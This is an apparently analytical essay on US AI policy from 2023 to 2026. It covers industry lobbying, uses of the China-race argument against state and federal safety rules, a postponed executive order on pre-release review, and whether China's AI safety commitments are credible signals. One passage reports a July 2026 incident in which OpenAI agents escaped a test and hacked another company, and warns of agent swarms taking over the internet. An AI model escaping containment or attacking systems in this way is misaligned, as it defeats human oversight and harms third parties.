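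OpenAI argued more from American leadership than from safety, so most of its requests did not depend on the claim that China was reckless. The word "safety" appears three times in its letter, including once in the name of the AI Safety Institute, though Platformer reported that it appeared only once. Platformer was right that companies had adapted to an administration with little interest in safety, and it thought Anthropic had presented its concerns about AI risk as national security concerns for the same reason. In June 2023, Sam Altman told a conference in Beijing that making advanced AI safe would need China's researchers. DeepSeek's rise may have changed OpenAI's view of the competition by 2025, but it was no reason to stop wanting Chinese help with safety.

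### The plan of July 2025

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It listed more than 90 actions for federal agencies but did not itself change any law. At the launch, Trump said America was "going to win" the AI race, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the announcement "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*.

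The companies got some of what they had asked for.

| Request | Who made it | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, but preempted nothing |
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Left copyright out of the plan, though Trump supported the companies' view in his speech |
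| Support for open models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Made encouraging them a priority |
| Government testing for security risks | Anthropic, with voluntary versions from OpenAI and Google | Gave the renamed AI Safety Institute a role in evaluating frontier models |
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Promised better enforcement, but had just agreed to let H20 sales to China resume |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft | Included them |

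Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but it still called for strict export controls and transparency standards. Companies like to be seen as influential, and "reflect" may mean only that the plan and the submission agree.

The companies' submissions and the plan often agreed because the companies had copied the administration. OpenAI put a quotation from Trump's January order at the top of its letter, and Anthropic praised his existing efforts to expand the energy supply. The White House was following its own policy when it published a plan for dominance and more energy. In March, Platformer predicted that technology companies would get "much of what they asked for", reasoning that the administration had already made its intentions clear.

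A plan with 90 actions was also likely to include something from any long list of requests. Many respondents asked for the same things, so even if the consultation affected the plan, it would be hard to credit one company. Mistral, a French developer with an office in California, wanted support for open models as much as Meta did. DeepSeek's success gave officials an obvious reason to want competitive American open models without any prompting from Meta. VentureBeat's *Why open source AI became an American national priority* connects the new priority on open models to the race with China.

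A single match between a company's submission and later policy can be misleading evidence of influence. In April 2025, a month after Anthropic's submission, the administration began to require licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In May this would have looked like a success for Anthropic, but in July, after lobbying by Nvidia, the administration said it would grant the licences.

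Better evidence would be a proposal that nobody else had made, an official draft that changed after the submissions arrived, or a passage copied from one of them. Copying would be easy to miss because OpenAI and Google both stated that the government could reuse their text without attribution. The companies also had other ways to reach officials. Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House on 21 January to announce Stargate, more than two weeks before the consultation opened.

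## How the China argument was used against AI safety rules, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, investors and politicians had already been citing China to argue against safety rules for almost two years. The argument was used in five disputes between 2023 and 2026, with very different results.

### Andreessen's essay and California's SB 1047

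In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay opposing AI safety regulation. According to Transformer, he called Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk" of the technology. He wrote that Beijing saw AI as a way to control its population and meant to spread that approach abroad. He proposed letting American companies build AI as fast as they could.

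Andreessen was making an ambition claim. He dismissed as superstition the idea that AI might turn on humanity, so his argument did not depend on Chinese laboratories being careless.

The first big fight over a specific rule was in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

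Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill. Some opponents said the bill would help China, especially by discouraging American developers from publishing open models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made the milder argument that AI mattered too much to national security and competitiveness for states to regulate it. But most of the campaign was about California. Opponents warned that start-ups would suffer, that companies would leave the state, and that developers would be liable for what other people did with their open models. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Anthropic told him the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

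Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and so might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Chinese competition looked much stronger by then, after DeepSeek released R1, so fear of China probably did not decide the veto.

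### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to their tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. The clause went further than OpenAI's request for preemption because it included no federal testing scheme to replace the state laws.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style regulation would get in the way. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a pause on state AI laws, and he testified for one in May 2025. He argued that states were considering about a thousand AI bills, that only large companies could afford to comply with dozens of different laws, and that China was now close enough for the delay to matter.

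Thierer's argument can hold even if Chinese developers are as careful as American ones, but only if state laws slow American developers considerably. His evidence for that was weaker than his evidence about the number of bills. Many of the thousand bills covered matters such as faked videos or government agencies' own use of AI, and most state bills never pass.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has called the China argument a fraud, though he takes the threat from China seriously. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, Murphy demanded that Congress make AI regulation a national priority. But "fraud" implies that the argument's proponents do not believe it, which is hard to show. Thierer opposed technology regulation long before Chinese AI became a concern, so China is probably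 an additional reason for a view he already held.

The ban's opponents mostly talked about its effects on Americans. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. They wanted to keep state laws that protected children, consumers and, in Tennessee, musicians whose voices AI could imitate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt. Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband money, and then by agreeing with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

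Many of the Republicans who voted to remove the ban were China hawks. Josh Hawley of Missouri had introduced a bill that January to cut American AI off from China almost completely, yet he was among the ban's loudest critics. Senators could share Cruz's fear of China and still think states should protect children from chatbots.

The White House kept pressing for preemption. In November 2025 Trump wrote that China would "easily catch us" unless the US had a single federal standard. Congress left preemption out of that year's defence bill, and in December he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, he justified the order on grounds of national and economic security. But Semafor reported that by May 2026 the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek regulation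 in the states. That permission is hard to reconcile with the claim that state rules would give China the lead, unless the White House objected only to rules that the industry disliked.

### Campaign money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It began with more than $100 million and supported candidates who wanted light federal rules instead of state ones.

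Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group's leaders said that laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race. The governor signed a weakened version of the act in December 2025.

Voters in Manhattan instead saw advertisements from an affiliate of Leading the Future that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the immigration authorities find people to deport. Bores said he had left over that work, and Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's backers, co-founded Palantir. The group may have thought AI regulation too popular to attack directly. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a poll in which 79 per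 cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

The Meta-backed American Edge Project invoked China more directly, in its advertisements about AI. Meta also set up its own super PACs for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safety rules. The group also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so both campaigns presented themselves as tough on Beijing.

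A candidate's win or loss in the primaries or the November 2026 elections is weak evidence of how well the China argument works if the advertisements in that race were about something else. The money may have more effect on legislators who are never targeted. A state senator who expects a group to spend millions against her can quietly drop a bill, whatever she thinks of China.

### The order that Trump postponed

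Officials' alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led to the executive order of May 2026. Kahn reports that several departments spent weeks negotiating the text and that Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. Most of the draft that Gizmodo published directed the government to protect its own networks, hire cybersecurity specialists and set up a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws.

One section of the draft covered the review of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide how capable of cyberattacks a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could let the government examine it for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies, which the government would help choose. The public might have waited longer, since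 this first release would be limited to those partners. But companies could decline to take part, and under the draft's terms nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to the signing of an AI executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker" (Nextgov, *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

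News reports disagree about who talked Trump out of signing the order, but all mention David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March. Officials had thought Sacks would not oppose the order, and one told reporters that he had called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Gizmodo reports that he approached Trump on Wednesday night, while Frazier and Rozenshtein put the call on Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that both disputed this. Musk wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor's sources still counted both men among those who persuaded the White House, partly through sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and the vice-president's staff.

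Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review would slow them down and give China an edge, and that a later administration could make the review compulsory. The China argument depended heavily on that last point, because a company that feared losing ground to DeepSeek could have refused a voluntary review. Sacks had to assume that officials would in practice punish companies that refused, or that the scheme would soon become law.

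That assumption was reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein favoured the order, and Frazier had earlier called for a similar review period. But they accept that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one, and that a company that waits 90 days ships later than one that does not. The government might have struggled to keep up, since by one count developers had recently released six models in three months.

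However, companies still faced government restrictions without the order. Kahn reports that the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while it paid less attention to a similar OpenAI model. If government delay helps China, unwritten, case-by-case restrictions may help it as much as a published review with a time limit.

China may not have been Trump's main reason. Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". None of the reported arguments was about Chinese recklessness. In his warning, Sacks assumed only that China would use any American delay to catch up.

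Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed the order. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a Wired report reposted by the University of Georgia, says senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The signed version, set out in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made one important change.

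| Provision | Draft of May | Text signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | The section authorises none | Same wording |
| Who decides which models are covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting others | Same |
| Commerce Department's part in designing the scheme | Its standards agency consulted | The secretary consulted, through that agency |

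Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with more than the shorter window. A source told Axios that he also secured a voluntary framework, limited it to advanced models, and pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. These provisions were already in the May draft, so Sacks did not add them in June, though he may have defended them against officials who wanted a compulsory scheme.

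The China argument helped delay the order by twelve days and may have helped shorten the review by two-thirds. The shorter review has another likely cause, though. Pigman reports that technology companies had been asking for 14 days, and a shorter review would let them release products sooner. The delay is still the clearest case of the argument holding up a specific measure, because the president gave it as his reason on the day.

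*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the signed order pleased neither side. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Thierer called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and feared that open-ended orders would lead officials to seek control over other parts of AI development, including content. This criticism was about the American government's power and did not depend on China having an AI industry.

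### The September dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was responding partly to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, and partly to the growing use of AI to build better AI. He warned that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. He wanted to slow development enough for safety work to catch up, which he thought might take a year or two.

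*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes the co-founder's three-step plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their staff and training methods. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

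Amodei doubted that China would go far up that ladder. In remarks quoted by *Silly* (2026), a blog post hostile to him, he said that agreeing a "speed limit" with Beijing was "going to be very difficult" because AI had such military value. In January he had written that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped. He therefore insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, and he wanted tighter chip controls and better protection against the theft of models. Amodei accepted much of the non-reciprocity claim, but he believed that America could use its lead to gain time if it kept China from closing the gap.

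Trump rejected the proposal two days later. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). He also claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The newspaper paraphrased this as a conspiracy "perpetuated by China", which goes further than he did. But in the same post he told "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware, and readers could easily conclude that critics of AI were working for China.

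Trump gave no evidence for this. A rival government might be as pleased by an American who warns of a real danger as by one who invents a danger, so China's pleasure would not show that the warning was false. China also did not sound pleased, since its foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering".

Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes another post in which Trump said that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot". If so, it had more room to slow down than Amodei's opponents implied. But someone who thinks the danger is a hoax sees no reason to give up any of that lead by slowing down.

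Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took the danger more seriously. He said that Congress had to make sure the models were safe, but "cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap [presumably overtake] us". Amodei wanted slower progress with outside checks and had not asked for a moratorium. In that remark, Johnson did not address how far the United States could go in that direction without China overtaking it.

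Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the non-reciprocity claim most plainly. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He spoke on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not responding to it. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests he was addressing Americans who opposed data centres near their homes.

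Bessent answered the essay in testimony to a House committee on 15 September. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he warned that large laboratories might use regulation to shut out competitors and argued for more open models. He also said it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology.

He came closer to a recklessness claim in an October interview with Axios, which the Egyptian news site El Balad summarised. He said China could not be allowed to overtake the United States, and warned that Chinese models with 80 or 90 per cent of the ability of American ones might become available to anyone in the world without safeguards. This is a reasonable worry about any powerful model that people can download, including American ones, because users can remove its safeguards. But Bessent had asked for more American open models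 a few weeks earlier.

Bessent's position was more complicated than his slogans suggested. In May he was reportedly among the officials who wanted Trump to sign the order. In October he criticised "alarmism" but, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), also accepted the case for safe development and more cooperation with China.

Other opponents of the slowdown hardly mentioned China. Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending" they needed permission. He suspected that they wanted a cartel and protection from lawsuits. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that costly rules would stifle new companies and benefit Anthropic. These objections don't depend on China, so supporters of the slowdown have to answer them separately.

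Congress did not pass a law to slow development in the weeks that followed. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the ban on state laws in 2025, proposed putting government auditors in AI laboratories and creating a federal "kill switch". It was unclear whether Johnson would allow a vote. At the end of September, Trump and several technology companies signed a non-binding agreement that included outside auditors. Amodei opposed broad preemption of state laws in a second essay that autumn, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi.

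The administration was also negotiating with the Chinese government, which it said would not pause. In September the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that Bessent described the dialogue's terms in New York in November. The governments would compare methods of testing advanced models before release and warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow down.

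## Whether China's AI safety commitments are credible signals

China's agreement to a regular dialogue follows many statements about AI safety that its officials and companies have made since 2023. People who think China takes the danger seriously cite these statements as evidence. Sceptics answer that promises are easy to make, but this does not settle much, because people keep many promises that were easy to make. Economists and political scientists have worked out more precisely when a statement should change a listener's mind.

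### When words carry information

Cheap talk is a statement whose speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still inform, but only to the extent that the speaker's and listener's interests overlap.

Suppose an AI system escapes from a Chinese laboratory. Only Beijing knows how serious the incident is on a scale from 0 to 1, and Washington thinks every value equally likely. Washington wants its response to match the seriousness of the incident, while Beijing wants a response 0.1 weaker, to limit the embarrassment. If Washington believed exact figures, Beijing would report an incident of 0.6 as 0.5. Once Washington learned to add 0.1, Beijing would subtract more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

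Beijing can still send a vaguer message credibly. It can call any incident below 0.7 "minor" and any incident above it "serious", and Washington can respond at the midpoint of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. For an incident of exactly 0.7, Beijing would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It therefore does better by saying "minor" below 0.7 and "serious" above it, so it has no reason to lie. But if Beijing wanted a response weaker than Washington would choose by a quarter of the scale or more, even this rough message would not be credible.

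General promises to be careful resemble that last case. A government would like foreigners to believe it is careful whether or not it is, because they may then ease their export controls or trust its products. Since a careless government would make the same promise as a careful one, the promise is almost no evidence of which kind is making it, though it may still be true.

A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would not find worth imitating. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly. A government can do something that costs money whether or not it fights, such as mobilising troops. Or it can make backing down harder, for example by issuing a public threat that voters would punish its leader for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average with the second method, although it made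 war more likely.

An AI laboratory makes an immediate sacrifice if it delays a profitable model for months of testing or gives much of its computing power to safety research. It has more to lose by abandoning its commitments later if it admits inspectors or accepts legal penalties for breaking its own rules. Foreigners also have to be able to see what the laboratory is giving up or risking, since a secret delay cannot reassure them.

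Chinese leaders have fewer ways to make their promises credible because voters can't punish them for backing down. Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese foreign policy, has argued that Beijing sometimes commits itself by allowing nationalist protests, because disappointing the protesters would be dangerous. There have been no such protests in China over AI safety, so the penalty for a broken promise would have to come from foreign governments or China's own regulators.

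### What China has signed and proposed

| Statement | Who made it, and to whom | Cost of making it | Who can check it | What breaking it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | China, 27 other countries and the EU, to one another | Almost none | No inspectors | Criticism |
| Company safety commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, to regulators, customers and foreign readers | Little to sign, more to carry out | Mostly the companies, though outsiders can test released models | No stated penalty |
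| China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | Chinese experts with government support, to foreign safety institutes | Staff time and the experts' reputations | Foreign institutes can see whether it takes part | Less access to foreign counterparts |
| Proposals for global AI governance, since 2023 | The Chinese government, mainly to the UN and developing countries | Little, and success would bring influence | There is not much to check | Disappointed partners |
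| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments, to each other | Officials' time and some political exposure | Each can see whether the other attends | The other government could end the talks |

None of the five is very costly, but they are not equally empty.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a British summit on AI safety. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, note that its signatories acknowledged possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Having signed it, the Chinese government would find it awkward to call the whole danger imaginary, so the signature is some evidence of China's official position. It is much weaker evidence of China's conduct, because the declaration is not binding, and even a binding treaty without inspectors did not stop the Soviet Union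 from making biological weapons.

At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, China stayed out of a joint government statement that was more specific about deciding when a risk becomes severe. A sceptic could conclude that Beijing signs only vague documents. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told that summit that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". A Chinese hawk who quoted this as proof of American recklessness would have poor evidence, because Vance was speaking to an audience and his remark did not change how any laboratory tested its models.

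A government's statements to its own officials and companies are usually better evidence than its statements to foreigners, because officials and companies may act on them and face consequences for ignoring them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore left international declarations out of their comparison of 44 American and Chinese documents, most of them from 2023 or later. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, some of the strongest agreement was on ordinary concerns, such as whether users can tell how a system works. The researchers also judged the degree of overlap themselves and did not formally measure how consistent their judgments were. The documents show that Chinese institutions discuss many of the same risks as American ones, but they don't show how much the Chinese institutions would give up to avoid those risks.

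China's proposals for global governance are weaker signals. President Xi Jinping launched an AI governance initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), Xi has called for a governance framework among developing countries while presenting China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Such a framework would win China influence and customers. A careless government would want those as much as a careful one, so the proposals do little to show which kind China has. An offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories would be much more informative, but the 2025 plan did not include one.

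The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is harder to classify. Its leaders describe it as China's counterpart to the British and American governments' AI-testing institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models and did not appear designed to, although several of its member institutions tested them. Its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua University. The government supported it, but their exact relationship was unclear.

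Beijing therefore spent little on the association and gave it no power to slow down a Chinese company. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. They are more impressed by the people involved, who include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Some of the experts had warned about catastrophic risks for years before the association existed, while the government's priority was economic growth, so their concern is probably sincere. That concern is evidence about Chinese scientists and advisers, and only indirectly about the leaders who would have to act on their advice.

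### What the Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed a set of AI safety commitments. These include testing their models for dangers, partly through "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "strong similarity" between the commitments and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risks. He called this a surprising consensus among leading developers in China and the United States.

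Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, thinks this reading gives too much weight to shared vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for protecting the Communist Party's rule as well as for preventing accidents. Colville compared the commitments with a technical standard that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month.

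Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standard. A body that helped draft the standard also co-wrote a set of sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu praised the government's cultural policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's named some but added official language about national unity.

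Singer compared promises about catastrophic risks, while Colville asked what Chinese institutions usually mean by safety, so they were partly answering different questions. A company can test whether its model helps people make chemical weapons and also train it to avoid discussing Uyghurs. Colville's evidence shows that political control comes first, but not that companies ignore everything else. His chatbot test was also small, and it measured censorship rather than carelessness about accidents.

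But his argument does weaken the commitments as a signal. A company cannot legally launch a chatbot to the Chinese public without passing the regulator's political tests, so it has to spend money on them regardless of what it thinks about catastrophic risk. A foreigner who hears that the company has a large red team does not know whether the team is looking for political content or catastrophic risks. The commitments would be more convincing if the companies published their tests for biological weapons or loss of control, with the results, so outsiders could repeat them.

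Colville also objects that a state's power to shape what people read through AI is itself a catastrophic risk, and many people outside China would agree. But this does not support the claim that China is reckless about AI, because a government that wants obedient chatbots may also be anxious to keep control of its models.

### American pledges by the same standard

American companies have made many promises that fail the same test. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models for safety before release, partly with outside experts. They gave up almost nothing by signing, and the document set no penalty for breaking the promise.

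That same month OpenAI made what looked like a costly promise to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Outsiders could not see how it divided its computing power. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team responsible had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company suffered bad publicity, but the public learned of the broken promise only because insiders talked.

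At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, agreed to publish safety policies by the following February. Each was to specify which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Most large American developers published something, although xAI produced only a draft. Zhipu and France's Mistral missed the deadline. The American companies did better, because critics can hold a company to a published policy. None of the companies that missed the deadline faced a formal penalty.

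A published policy can also allow a company to weaken its commitments later. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is sensible from the company's point of view, but it makes the promise depend on how OpenAI judges its rivals, including Chinese ones.

California's SB 53 made such promises more expensive to break. Since January 2026, the developers it covers have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation if they do not follow their published safety plans. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it lets the state punish a broken promise. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, as House Republicans proposed in 2025, these American safety plans would become less credible signals.

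### The US-China dialogue

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. He Lifeng's rank suggests that Beijing took the talks fairly seriously, though he was already China's chief trade negotiator.

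The US and Chinese governments' published accounts of their AI dialogue largely agree. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both say the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They differ mainly over the name, because the White House prefers "super intelligence". The matching accounts make it slightly harder for either government to back out, since the other could quote its public statements against it.

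A commitment is a weaker signal without a written text, as an agreement on military AI shows. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for AI to stay under human control but did not mention a military agreement.

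Keeping that promise could require China to give up a military advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than an enemy, and that human involvement would slow them down. If the United States could verify that China was giving up this advantage, it would learn something about China's attitude to risk. At present, the US government would have to take Beijing's word for it, and the public would have to rely on what Bessent says.

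The incident channel has better prospects because the two governments' interests overlap more. Neither wants a dangerous system spreading through its networks, and each would gain from an early warning. Beijing might still play down an accident at a Chinese company, as in the example above, but a rough warning that something serious had happened could be believable. The first Chinese warning about a Chinese model would also be more credible because it would hurt Beijing by giving Americans an argument for tighter controls on China.

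A channel between governments is of little use if one side doesn't answer. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments have not said publicly who will staff the AI channel or what should follow an alert.

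A government can also easily leave a dialogue. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI talks began as part of the trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end them even if both governments still feared an accident. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China objected, but Xi still met Trump and asked for closer coordination on AI safety. This is mild evidence that Beijing values the talks, although it also wanted lower tariffs and American restraint over Taiwan, among other things, from the meeting.

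### Beijing's answer to the slowdown proposal

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the proposal. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for the "open and inclusive development of AI", in Xinhua's translation (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

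Guo was dismissive, but he did not say outright that China would refuse to slow down. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the question he was answering mentioned both the calls for a slower pace and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. His complaint about fearmongering may have been mainly about Amodei's claim.

State media were blunter, with a Global Times editorial calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In the same newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and his American opponents both wanted to hold China back. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". This is the non-reciprocity claim in reverse, with the United States as the country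 that would not keep its side of a bargain. Chinese state media have their own reasons to exaggerate American hostility, so Ma's remark deserves the same suspicion as its American equivalents.

The episode supports the American version of the claim. No Chinese official took up the proposal or made a counter-offer. Mint, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure, and that the government treats AI as a source of economic growth and global power. If the Chinese government had been eager for a joint slowdown, September 2026 was a good time to say so, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured one.

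The support is limited because Amodei insisted on preserving the American lead, so his plan would have had China slow down and remain in second place. A government willing to accept equal limits might still reject that. The proposal also came from a company, and the American government was rejecting it too. Before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Washington has never offered to slow down if China does the same, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond.

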